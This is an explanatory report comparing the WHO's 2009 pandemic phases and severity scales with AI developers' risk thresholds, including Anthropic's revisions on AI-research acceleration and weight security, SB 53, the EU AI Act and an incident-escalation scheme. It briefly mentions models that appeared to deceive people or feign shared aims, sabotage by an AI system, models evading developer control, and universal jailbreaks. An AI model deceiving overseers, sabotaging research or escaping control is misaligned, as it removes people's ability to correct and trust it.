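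The two readings differ greatly, as Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods, so for better methods alone to double overall progress, they have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, the gain in labour has to be roughly the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, which she calls very uncertain.

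On these assumptions, AI would double researchers' productivity long before it doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. These self-reports are weak evidence, but even if they are several times too high, the company would have crossed the threshold under the reading it ruled out in April.

Anthropic narrowed the wording again in July. It decided that steady or slowing AI progress would not meet the threshold, even if that progress were still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools, because the threshold was meant to catch the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. Anthropic concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

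The more detailed wording has not produced agreement on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's models as of mid-July and listed the updated threshold among the changes to its policy. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported the company's conclusion that it had not reached the threshold, though it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The public version gave the acceleration as less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted version that the factor was 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, applied the same policy to METR's findings in early November and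 concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

On 9 November Anthropic published a system card, its safety report on a single model, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. A day later the company told investors that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress. The two statements are compatible, because the policy covers the pace of research as well as individual models, but a reader of one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

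Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's definitions had moved from simple statements to more specific detail. His heading for the passage, "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal", fairly describes how the threshold has worked in 2026. Anthropic has an idea of the danger it wants to catch, and it rewrites the text whenever somebody finds a case where the wording doesn't match that idea. The WHO did much the same when it dropped the condition about subtypes.

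Other developers' thresholds for AI research measure different things. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its "high" level at a model that helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 uses a substantial acceleration in AI progress, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. OpenAI's level concerns help to individual researchers, so by Cotra's reasoning a company would probably reach it well before the other two. If OpenAI announced that it had met its threshold and Anthropic announced that it had not met its own, nobody could infer which company was further ahead.

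A revision can make a threshold easier to reach in one respect and harder in another, as happened with Anthropic's upper threshold for biological weapons, which concerns weapons that nobody has made before. In version 3.0, it covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as an expert-backed team with moderate resources, to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must now "functionally substitute" for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit, which is a stricter requirement than significant help. Anthropic said the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". Whether the threshold went up or down overall depends on which of the two conditions a model would meet first.

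### Changes made close to the trigger

Anthropic published version 2.2 of the RSP on 14 May 2025, days before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The new version kept the capability thresholds but narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security, which is meant to prevent the theft of model weights, had to protect against. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access, so the standard no longer covered the people best placed to steal the weights.

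Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote and explained it by how it expected harm to occur. In its main scenario for weapons, many people get access to an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's safeguards on almost any request) than through theft. It thought the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference to the risk. For AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft.

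The argument about sabotage is sound within limits. The argument about weapons is weaker, because one thief is enough to cause the harm. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, undo the model's training to refuse requests, and share the result with any number of people. If few employees could steal the weights, a theft is less likely, but the damage from one would be no smaller.

The timing is a separate problem. Anthropic was about to be bound by the standard, and under the earlier wording it would have had to show protection against most of these insiders, find an equivalent interim measure or restrict the model. In its published reasons, Anthropic discusses how much security the risk calls for, but not whether it could have met the earlier standard in time. The change may have been justified, but a company that relaxes a requirement in the week it takes effect can expect people to assume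 that it could not comply.

In an earlier case, in October 2024, Anthropic changed two rules after failing to keep them. It disclosed on its policy page that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Its tests in one area had also not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer that the 2023 policy called for between a tested model and the threshold. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic's reasons were reasonable, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could yet predict a buffer with confidence. It also deserves credit for reporting the lapses.

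On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed this threshold as part of a broader restructuring. Little was lost in practice. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to have ASL-3 security, which it already had, and to explain how it was dealing with the risk of misaligned models. It had already begun publishing sabotage risk reports for that purpose, and the new policy required regular risk reports. But under the old policy, Anthropic would soon have had to make a simple public statement that its models could do the job of an entry-level researcher, and the new version removed that requirement.

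Critics accused the WHO of lowering its threshold so that it could raise the alarm. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, to raise its threshold and avoid having to declare it met. In November 2026, however, Anthropic declared its threshold for AI research met under the narrower July wording, and it did so on the basis of a forecast when it could have waited for proof. That counts against the worst reading of its changes that year, which is that they were meant to keep the threshold from being met. It would have been easier to believe that the changes were innocent if Anthropic had also reported the result under the old wording each time, at least for the models it was then assessing.

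Anthropic has handled its revisions more openly than the WHO handled its web page. It keeps old versions online, publishes marked-up copies of many of the changes and gives reasons in a changelog. But it promises only short notice. In version 2.2 the company committed to publishing a new text before it took effect, and version 3.4 allows publication on the day the text takes effect. The WHO's guidance went through months of public comment before anyone had to apply it.

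### Alarms that nobody wrote down

Some advocates of a pause worry less about developers rewording their commitments than about alarming capabilities that arrived before any commitments existed. People writing if-then commitments for AI in 2020 might well have agreed to halt development if a system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. These advocates propose that developers act as though the commitments existed and pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and those safeguards are in place. In their view, developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it hasn't strictly reached each milestone.

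A changelog cannot record the problem this complaint identifies, which is that people get used to each new capability as it arrives, so a threshold written afterwards will tend to sit just above what models can already do. Anthropic's replication threshold is a rare case in which a company wrote down what was considered alarming before people got used to it. Anthropic removed the automatic response to that threshold 13 months later.

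But an early guess about what will be dangerous can be wrong. In 2005 the WHO's experts expected the next pandemic virus to belong to a subtype that people had not met for decades, and a strict reading of their text would have excluded the virus that came. Somebody in 2020 may have imagined that a deceptive system would also be far more capable than the models that first showed such behaviour in tests. That would be a good reason to revise the commitment, provided that the people revising it explained what they had learned about the danger, and not just that nothing terrible had happened yet. A pause that lasted until safety researchers agreed would also be very long. In November 2026, after Anthropic had spent most of the year trying to define a threshold, they could not agree on whether the company had crossed it.

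## Measuring severity separately from spread

The WHO deliberately left severity out of its 2009 phases. While revising the guidance, it held two consultations, in April and May 2008. Experts there agreed that governments would need to know how dangerous a new virus was, but they did not settle on a way to measure it.

The WHO's Review Committee records their reasons. The same virus would do more harm in some countries than in others, depending on health services, the population's general health and how people behaved. Early data would be sparse, and what the first affected countries learned might not apply elsewhere. Severity could also change as the pandemic went on. Some experts worried that a numerical scale, such as 1 to 10, would suggest more precision than anyone could achieve.

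The United States already had such a scale. Its Pandemic Severity Index had five categories based on the case fatality rate, the share of people with the disease who die of it. The lowest category was for rates below 0.1% and the highest for rates above 2%. The WHO decided that countries varied too much for a fixed index to work globally. It preferred to have experts look at several indicators and then choose between "mild", "moderate" and "severe". The April 2009 guidance made an early assessment of severity one of the WHO's duties and changed "moderate" to "intermediate", but the WHO never defined the terms.

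These were good reasons to keep severity out of a trigger that had to work in the first weeks of an outbreak. They don't explain why the words had no definitions, since a rough scale can have stated ranges without being very precise.

### How the WHO settled on "moderate"

On 28 April 2009, the day after Chan declared Phase 4, WHO staff concluded that they did not have enough data to judge severity globally. At a teleconference the next day, Mexico reported seven deaths among 26 confirmed cases and 84 among 1,551 suspected ones. The United States had one death among 64 confirmed cases, and all 13 Canadian patients had mild illness. The fatality rate was 27%, 5%, 1.6% or zero, depending on which figures one used. Modellers at Imperial College London told the WHO confidentially that day that their best guess was a pandemic roughly as severe as that of 1957, or perhaps a little worse.

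On 5 May the affected countries rated their own outbreaks as intermediate or moderate. In six regional teleconferences on 1 June, participants agreed that the disease did not behave like seasonal influenza but was less severe than the 1918 pandemic. Some disliked the word "mild", and participants discussed replacing the scale with "moderate", "aggravated" and "severe". "Moderate", the middle rating in the 2008 consultations, would have become the lowest.

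The Emergency Committee agreed on 11 June to describe the pandemic's severity as "moderate". Chan's reasons were that most patients recovered without treatment, countries had about as much severe illness as in a normal influenza season, and most hospitals were coping. She expected a "bleaker picture" once the virus reached poorer countries.

The Review Committee criticised the WHO for using undefined words to describe both individual patients' illness and the pandemic as a whole. A listener in June 2009 could not tell whether "moderate" referred to the typical patient or to the total harm. The difference matters because a disease that is mild in nearly everyone who catches it can still fill hospitals if enough people catch it at once.

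### Why the early fatality rate was wrong

A case fatality rate is deaths divided by cases, and in April 2009 nobody had a reliable count of either. On 25 April the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2009) reported more than 854 cases of pneumonia in Mexico City, including 59 deaths. That is a fatality rate of about 7%, or 6% using the national total of nearly 1,000 cases. Both are far above 2%, where the top category of the US index began.

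But people with pneumonia are already seriously ill. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Mexico stepped up its surveillance on 17 April by looking for cases in hospitals, so the count would have missed a person who stayed at home with a fever. If the 854 cases were one in every 100 infections, and the authorities had found every death, there would have been 85,400 infections and a fatality rate of 0.07%, in the lowest category of the index. The one-in-100 figure is only an illustration, but nobody at the time could have ruled it out.

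Two weeks later, laboratories had confirmed many more cases, but the problem remained. WHO's *Influenza A (H1N1) virus* (2009), an update of 7 May, lists 42 deaths among 1,112 confirmed cases in Mexico (3.8%) and two among 642 in the United States (0.3%), a twelvefold difference in rates for the same virus on the same day. Part of the gap may have been real. *Impact of antiviral treatment and hospital admission delay on risk of death*, a study of Mexican patients, cites evidence that Mexico had a higher death toll in 2009 than other countries, and mentions treatment and underlying health as possible causes. Even perfect counts might therefore have shown different severity in different places, as the experts of 2008 had warned.

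Delay biases the rate in the opposite direction. People who die of influenza die some time after falling ill, and others catch the disease in the meantime, so today's deaths come from an earlier, smaller group of cases. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which cases double every two weeks and deaths are recorded three weeks after cases. Over those three weeks, cases grow by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, so a disease that kills 1% of patients would appear to kill about 0.36%.

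Statisticians can correct for the delay if they know how long patients take to die. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2009) presents a method for this. It tests the method on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, where the final fatality rate was known, and then applies it to H1N1. The method still divides by confirmed cases, so it doesn't correct for uncounted mild cases.

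The two errors don't cancel out. With the illustrative figures above, uncounted cases would make the rate 100 times too high and delay would make it 2.8 times too low, leaving it about 36 times too high. For a disease that puts almost everyone in hospital, few cases would go uncounted, and the early rate would probably be too low. An official therefore has to know roughly what kind of disease it is to know whether to adjust the rate up or down.

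Severity was still hard to measure months into the 2009 pandemic. *The severity of pandemic H1N1 influenza in the United States* reports over 209,000 confirmed cases and 3,205 deaths worldwide by 11 September 2009, a crude fatality rate of 1.5%. The later estimate for Americans with symptoms was 0.02%.

Other evidence from Mexico gave experts better reasons to worry. The WHO's Review Committee cites a study of 899 patients admitted to Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June. Of these, 58 became critically ill, and about 24 of the 58 (41%) died. The disease disproportionately affected young people. The death rate among critically ill patients in Canada was about a third as high, which was still worrying. These death rates could be calculated without finding the mild cases, but they did not measure how likely an infected person was to need a hospital bed. Admissions also partly reflected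 policy, since Mexico at first hospitalised every case to slow the spread, and some countries admitted all pregnant women who caught the virus.

The committee concluded that severity remained uncertain throughout mid-2009, well after governments had to order vaccine. It thought rates of hospitalisation, complications and death from the first affected countries would have been more useful than continuing to count cases.

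### Scoring transmissibility and severity on two scales

The United States later replaced its index with a framework by CDC researchers that uses separate scales to score how easily a virus spreads and how ill it makes people. *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017) explains that the old index used the same illness rate, 30% of Americans, for every pandemic, so only the fatality rate could vary. Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2013) describe the new framework in *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics*.

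The number of deaths is the population multiplied by the share who fall ill and the share of the ill who die. In 2009 about 20% of 309 million Americans had symptoms and about 0.02% of those died, which gives roughly 12,000 deaths. A virus that made a tenth as many people ill but was ten times as deadly would kill the same number but need a different response. Reed and colleagues suggest early treatment for everyone who is ill when severity is high. When the disease is very common but no more severe than usual, officials should try to slow its spread and prepare schools and employers for absences.

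The framework has two stages. Early in a pandemic, officials rate it on each scale only as "low-moderate" or "moderate-high", which gives four possible combinations. Reed and colleagues set the dividing line for the fatality rate at 1%, ten times higher than in the later stage, because the early American estimate in 2009, 0.3%, had turned out to be about ten times too high.

This correction works for the United States figure of 7 May 2009, since 0.3% falls on the low side, but not for Mexico's, since 3.8% falls on the high side. The framework also uses other indicators, including the ratio of deaths to hospital admissions, with a dividing line at 10%. If all the deaths in the Mexican study were among the critically ill, the ratio there was about 3%, which would have correctly put Mexico on the low side, although its policy of admitting every case would have lowered the ratio.

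Once better data arrive, officials move to a five-point scale for transmissibility and a seven-point scale for severity, and take the median score on each. The 2009 pandemic scored 3 for transmissibility and 2 for severity.

| Measure (United States, 2009) | Value | Score | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the community with symptoms | 20% | 3 of 5 | Under 10%; over 25% |
| Share of household contacts who fall ill | 13% | 3 of 5 | Under 5%; over 21% |
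| People each case infects when nobody is immune | 1.4 | 3 of 5 | Under 1.1; over 1.8 |
| Peak share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness | 7% | 3 of 5 | 1–3%; over 13% |
| Share of people with symptoms who die | 0.02% | 2 of 7 | Under 0.02%; over 1% |
| Deaths as a share of hospital admissions | 4.7% | 2 of 7 | Under 3%; over 18% |

The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 lie near 2009 on this chart, and 1918 is in the corner where both scores are high. But an average can hide large differences between groups. In 2009, Americans under 18 scored 5 for transmissibility and 1 for severity, because 26% of them fell ill and only about one in 20,000 of those died. The high rate of illness helps explain why children's risk of death rose so far above a typical season's even though hardly any sick children died. People over 65 caught the virus less often, but those who did were more likely to die.

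The WHO took longer to produce a tool of its own. In 2011 the World Health Assembly recommended that it measure the severity of every influenza epidemic, and in March 2017 it launched the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA). WHO's *Frequently asked questions on PISA* lists four indicators:

- transmissibility
- the seriousness of the disease
- morbidity and mortality, the total amount of illness and death
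- the impact on healthcare capacity

The last two were a single indicator until the second edition, published in 2024. WHO's *Pandemic influenza severity assessment (PISA)* describes the method as a comparison with previous years, using thresholds that each country derives from its own data. Countries are supposed to run the assessment every season so that they have a baseline and some practice when a pandemic comes.

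In *Assessment of Influenza Severity in Bhutan*, Dorji, Dorji and colleagues (2025) averaged the influenza curves of five earlier years and used confidence limits of 40%, 90% and 97.5% around the average peak as the cut-offs for "moderate", "high" and "extraordinary". Below "moderate" are "low" and a level for activity under the epidemic threshold. The numerical cut-offs differ by country. In Bhutan, a week becomes "moderate" at 4,620 reported acute respiratory infections and "extraordinary" at 6,040.

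Bhutan's results for 2019 support keeping the indicators separate, because a single score would have made that year's two waves look much more alike than they were. In the first wave, all three measures of transmission were low, but one of the two measures based on severe hospital cases was high and the other moderate. In the second wave, two measures of transmission were high, while both hospital measures were moderate.

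PISA has no single rating for 2009 because it came eight years later and compares each country with its own past. Chan's description of June 2009 suggests that many countries would have rated illness, death and the strain on hospitals as low or moderate. Countries where the virus spread outside the usual season would probably have rated transmission higher.

PISA would not have helped much in April 2009. WHO's *Considerations for surveillance, monitoring and investigations during an influenza pandemic* (2025), a draft for public consultation, recommends PISA when a virus is spreading in communities and routine surveillance is detecting it. Before that, countries have to investigate the first cases and their households. The draft asks for weekly ratings of three of PISA's indicators but expects ratings of the fourth, seriousness, perhaps monthly. At that pace, each country would have rated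 seriousness once or twice in the six weeks between Phase 5 and Phase 6.

### Who can use a dangerous AI capability

The same two axes apply to AI. The severity of a capability is how much harm one use of it could do, and its spread is how many people or systems can use it. A developer can choose, at least at first, who gets to use a model, whereas a health agency cannot choose how many people catch a virus.

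The choice is hardest to reverse when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it cannot then count the users or withdraw the model. If somebody discovers a dangerous capability a month after release, the developer can no longer limit its spread.

Suppose instead that the developer offers the same model only to a thousand vetted laboratories and security firms. The capability is just as severe, but the developer knows who has it, can monitor how they use it and can cut off their access. Many commercial models fall in between, because anyone can use them but safeguards block the dangerous capability. Its spread then depends on how many people can get round the safeguards. Nobody knows that number, just as nobody knew how many mild infections there were in Mexico, and it can rise overnight if someone publishes a universal jailbreak.

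A model used only by the developer's own staff has the fewest human users, which keeps spread very low for weapons risks unless someone steals the weights. This is much less reassuring if the concern is sabotage by the model or a runaway acceleration of AI research, since neither needs an outside user. A developer can run thousands of copies with access to its own code and computing clusters, so for these dangers it should measure spread by the number of copies and what they are allowed to do.

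Multiplying the two scores works less well for AI than for influenza. A pandemic's toll is the sum of many small risks, so a virus that infects half as many people does about half the harm. With a weapon of mass destruction, one successful use may cause nearly all the harm, and spread mainly changes the chance that it happens. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one user in ten million would attempt an attack. A model with 100 million users would then lead to about ten attempts. With 1,000 users, the chance of any attempt would be about one in 10,000, even without vetting. Restricting access is therefore a powerful safeguard even for a very severe capability, as long as the restriction holds.

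Severity also depends on the people exposed. In May 2009 the WHO published a framework that assessed the virus alongside the population's vulnerability and capacity to respond. A model that finds software flaws does less damage where organisations fix them quickly, so the same capability can become more or less dangerous even if the model does not change.

### Which axis existing thresholds use

Most AI thresholds describe severity and deal with spread indirectly or not at all. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons is a partial exception, because it concerns help to people with basic technical backgrounds, which implies many potential attackers. The upper threshold concerns much greater damage and expert-backed teams, of which there are far fewer. Neither threshold depends on how many people have access to the model.

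California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds for severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. These figures are clearer than words such as "catastrophic" or "significantly". But the single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up through many small events, as the toll of seasonal influenza does.

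The EU AI Act of 2024 considers both severity and spread. It defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach in the European market. When the European Commission decides whether to classify a model as posing such a risk, one criterion is whether the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This measure of spread is unusually easy to check, but it would miss a model that only its developer uses.

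The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, calls for developers to set their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, refer to capabilities and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Developers may add estimates of risk, and the code lists release strategy and the number of users among the sources of risk they should consider. A company could therefore build a two-axis scale, but it could also define its tiers by capability alone.

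| Threshold | Severity | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lower weapons threshold | "Catastrophic", with no figure | Indirectly, through the skill an attacker needs |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Not measured |
| EU AI Act, reach | Not measured | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| EU code of practice, risk tiers | Capability levels that each developer defines | Optional |

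None of these texts explains how to estimate the harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) finds that the EU rules, SB 53 and the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 all recommend risk assessments but leave most of the method undefined. The code calls for "state of the art" methods, but there is no consensus on what these are. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and assign a probability to each, but a general-purpose AI system can fail or be misused in too many ways to list them all.

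Some existing methods keep the two axes separate. Jackson and colleagues describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a cybersecurity framework that estimates how often attacks will occur and how much each would cost before combining the two. Its designers had in mind human attackers with fairly stable abilities, so it doesn't account for AI systems that act by themselves or improve quickly. Another approach adapts nuclear-style risk assessment to AI, giving risk levels in broad bands and recording the assumptions behind them. In 2008, the WHO's experts asked for much the same thing, a simple scale with a clear indication of what was unknown.

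### Compute and perplexity

Some thresholds measure training compute rather than severity or spread. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and an auditor can check it against hardware records.

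Training compute is only loosely related to what a model can do, and the relation changes over time. Anthropic estimates that better algorithms make training 2.8 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a little over two years after a model is trained at the threshold, a developer could match it with a tenth of the compute. A fixed compute threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses while working on a problem.

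These faults matter less if crossing the line only obliges a company to look more closely. Both laws use the line in roughly this way, since large developers above it have to assess risks, publish information and report incidents, but don't have to stop. The same number would be much harder to defend as a rule for halting development.

A proposal from OpenAI has started a similar argument about a different indicator. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the yardstick, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.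 Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is ten, and a better model has a lower figure.

Perplexity has several advantages as an indicator. It takes little compute to calculate, changes gradually and is available long before release. It also doesn't require anyone to foresee a particular danger, whereas the need to do so tends to cause problems for thresholds on weapons or AI research.

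Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. This can make it much better at writing software or carrying out long plans without making it any better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models this way.

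A company could easily game a perplexity limit because it would want a bad score, whereas on most tests it would have to make its model look better than it is. Almost any damage to the model's predictions would worsen its score on the agreed text.

Kaplan has the stronger case against using perplexity as the only limit. Like perplexity, the WHO's count of countries was easy to check but didn't reflect how dangerous the disease was. Spread is at least a direct factor in the death toll, though, while perplexity is further removed from harm, because two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do and how many people can use them. Altman and Brockman's proposal partly allows for this by requiring companies to show adequate safeguards, which nobody could judge from perplexity alone. Like compute, perplexity could reasonably determine when a company has to run more demanding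 tests.

### When an AI incident should become an international matter

All these thresholds concern what a model might do. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose criteria for events that have already begun, which makes their scheme the closest AI counterpart to the WHO's rules for declaring an international emergency. They suggest eight checks in sequence:

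1. AI must have been a cause of the incident.
2. The incident must fall within scope, which excludes military use, for example.
3. Some events go straight to international escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights and a developer's loss of control over a model.
4. For other events, assessors decide whether to treat the incident alone or as part of a pattern.
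5. They rate the harm on a five-level scale.
6. If the harm falls short of the threshold, they ask whether countries need to cooperate to contain its spread.
7. They also ask whether any irreversible harm reaches beyond the country affected.
8. A near miss can justify an alert if it reveals a weakness that other developers or countries may share.

This sequence checks severity and spread separately, and an incident that does limited damage can still qualify because it is spreading. The third check avoids the problem of April 2009 because it doesn't require a measurement of severity. Gomez and Machado justify this by the short time available to intervene and the fact that nobody sees the whole chain of events. A developer may discover that someone has copied its weights but is unlikely to see what the thief does with them. If a rule requires proof of harm, that developer may have nothing to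 report until people have been hurt. A regulator would still have to decide how much help counts as help with a weapon, which is no easier here than in a capability threshold.

Gomez and Machado compared their criteria with the EU AI Act and SB 53 and tested them on real incidents. They found that rules written for single incidents can miss manipulation or psychological harm, which may become visible only across many cases. They also found that some legal tests would be hard to apply quickly. For example, one category of serious incident in the EU Act requires a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights, and lawyers could argue for months over whether one has occurred. Gomez and Machado recommend agreeing in advance on measurable substitutes for such tests.

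They acknowledge that their own scheme has gaps too. Existing scales of harm lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological damage. Detecting a pattern across several companies' products requires shared definitions and agreements to exchange data. Some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and investigative journalists found them. Influenza surveillance also depends on outside sources, as it did on the local reports from La Gloria.

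## What an alert sets in motion, and how it ends

When the WHO declared Phase 6 in June 2009, it activated contracts that it had not signed and could not change. Several wealthy countries had agreed in advance to buy vaccine if a pandemic came, and the WHO's declaration triggered some of these advance-purchase agreements. Influenza vaccine takes months to produce, and the world's factories could make enough for only a fraction of the population. A government that waited to learn how dangerous a new virus was might have found every dose sold.

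Britain had vaccine agreements that would take effect automatically if the WHO classified the outbreak as a pandemic. According to Adam Oliver of the London School of Economics, the government announced in May 2009 that it could obtain vaccine for the entire population under these agreements. On 15 May, it also confirmed that it had secured up to 90 million doses of "pre-pandemic" vaccine, according to a timeline published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Three days later, Alan Johnson was in Geneva urging Chan to hold off on Phase 6, partly because he feared for the supply of seasonal vaccine.

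The WHO had no power over that. Its Review Committee noted that the choice between seasonal and pandemic vaccine lay entirely with manufacturers and major purchasers, and Johnson's government was a major purchaser. His fear also proved exaggerated in at least one case. The manufacturer Sanofi Pasteur told a French National Assembly inquiry that it had interrupted seasonal production only briefly, to make H1N1 vaccine for clinical trials, and had then finished the seasonal run as planned.

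### France's 94 million doses

Sanofi Pasteur had held a pandemic contract with the French state since 2005. According to evidence given to the Assemblée nationale inquiry, the WHO's move to Phase 5 and then Phase 6 was the justification for activating that contract and a similar one with Novartis. In July 2009 the state ordered 28 million doses from Sanofi Pasteur at €6.25 each before tax and 16 million from Novartis at €9.34. Another 50 million, chiefly from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), brought the firm orders to 94 million. Experts at the time expected each person to need two doses, so the orders were enough for 47 million people, about three-quarters of the population.

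The WHO's alert helps explain when France bought vaccine, but the government chose how much to buy. On 20 May the national public health institute had projected that 8 to 20 million people might catch the virus, which at two deaths per 1,000 cases meant 16,000 to 40,000 deaths. A report by the Sénat, the upper house, says the national audit office (the Cour des comptes) could not establish where the fatality rate had come from. The auditors also found that manufacturers had made governments compete for vaccine from the first days of May, so France began negotiating before it had decided whom to vaccinate.

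The director general of health had warned before the prime minister approved the order in early July that the vaccine would probably arrive in the middle of the pandemic wave. It could protect the people who took it, but it would come too late to slow the virus. France nevertheless set up vaccination centres to serve 75% of the population and opened them on 12 November without revising the plan. By then the virus had proved stable and the disease mostly mild, and polls showed that fewer and fewer people intended to be vaccinated. Tests had also shown that one dose was enough for most people. The centres served about a tenth of the people they were designed for.

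France cancelled 50 million doses and received 44 million. The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in *En chiffres* that 5.36 million people were vaccinated. According to its article *Un rapport accusateur sur la négociation des vaccins*, the country used 13.4% of the doses delivered, or about 5.9 million. France gave some of the unused doses to the WHO. It had incinerated 19.4 million by the end of 2011, according to the newspaper's *L'ÉPRUS détruit ses derniers stocks*.

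The vaccine cost €382.7 million, including tax and the compensation paid to manufacturers. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *H1N1 la gestion Bachelot épinglée par la Cour des comptes* gives the auditors' total for the whole response as €662.6 million, or roughly €124 per person vaccinated. That total is about €150 million more than the health minister had announced. Other published totals are as high as €760 million.

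The compensation came to €48.5 million, or about €1 for each cancelled dose, so cancelling was much cheaper than buying the doses at even the lower of the two known prices, which was over €6. The senator Alain Milon argued, in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un pilotage interministériel à revoir*, that France should have cancelled more doses, and sooner. But the contracts made it easier to increase the order than to reduce it. They included options to go from 94 million to 130 million doses, and the auditors criticised the lack of clauses for adjusting to uncertainty about quantities and delivery dates.

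Britain had the same problem. It planned to buy 132 million doses from GSK and Baxter, but an official review led by Deirdre Hine found that neither advance agreement contained a break clause (The Independent, *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*). Baxter later agreed to one, but GSK refused to end its contract (BBC News, *Swine flu vaccine contracts 'lacked get out clauses'*). Hine still thought Britain was justified in spending £1.2 billion on its preparation and response. She recommended that future agreements leave the final quantity flexible (David Williams, Public Finance). Her recommendation seems right. It was reasonable to reserve vaccine before anyone knew how severe the pandemic would be, but the buyers had no cheap way to reduce their orders once they knew.

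The contracts also determined which countries had to wait. Many manufacturers had promised so much of their output to rich countries that little was left for United Nations agencies to buy. The WHO had to negotiate donations with companies and governments, one legal agreement at a time, and donated vaccine became available only in late February 2010. By the end of May the WHO had sent 38.8 million doses to 60 countries.

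Antiviral drugs moved much faster. The WHO already had a stockpile and had tested its shipping plan in 2008, during a rumour about H5N1 that proved false. On 2 May 2009 it decided to release the drugs. The first shipments arrived on 7 May and the last on 25 May. The plan still worked when the drugs were no longer meant for containment, once the manufacturer, Roche, had agreed to new terms for its donation.

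### Six phases and three responses

The WHO's Review Committee called the 2009 phase structure "needlessly complex" because it had more stages than distinct responses. The main actions in the guidance support this criticism.

| Stage | Main action |
|---|---|
| Phases 1, 2 and 3 | All countries write, rehearse and coordinate their plans |
| Phase 4 | Affected countries attempt rapid containment; others get ready to respond |
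| Phases 5 and 6 | Affected countries carry out their national plans; others get ready to respond imminently |
| Post-peak period | Countries evaluate, recover and prepare for a second wave |
| Possible new wave | Countries respond |
| Post-pandemic period | Countries evaluate, revise their plans and recover |

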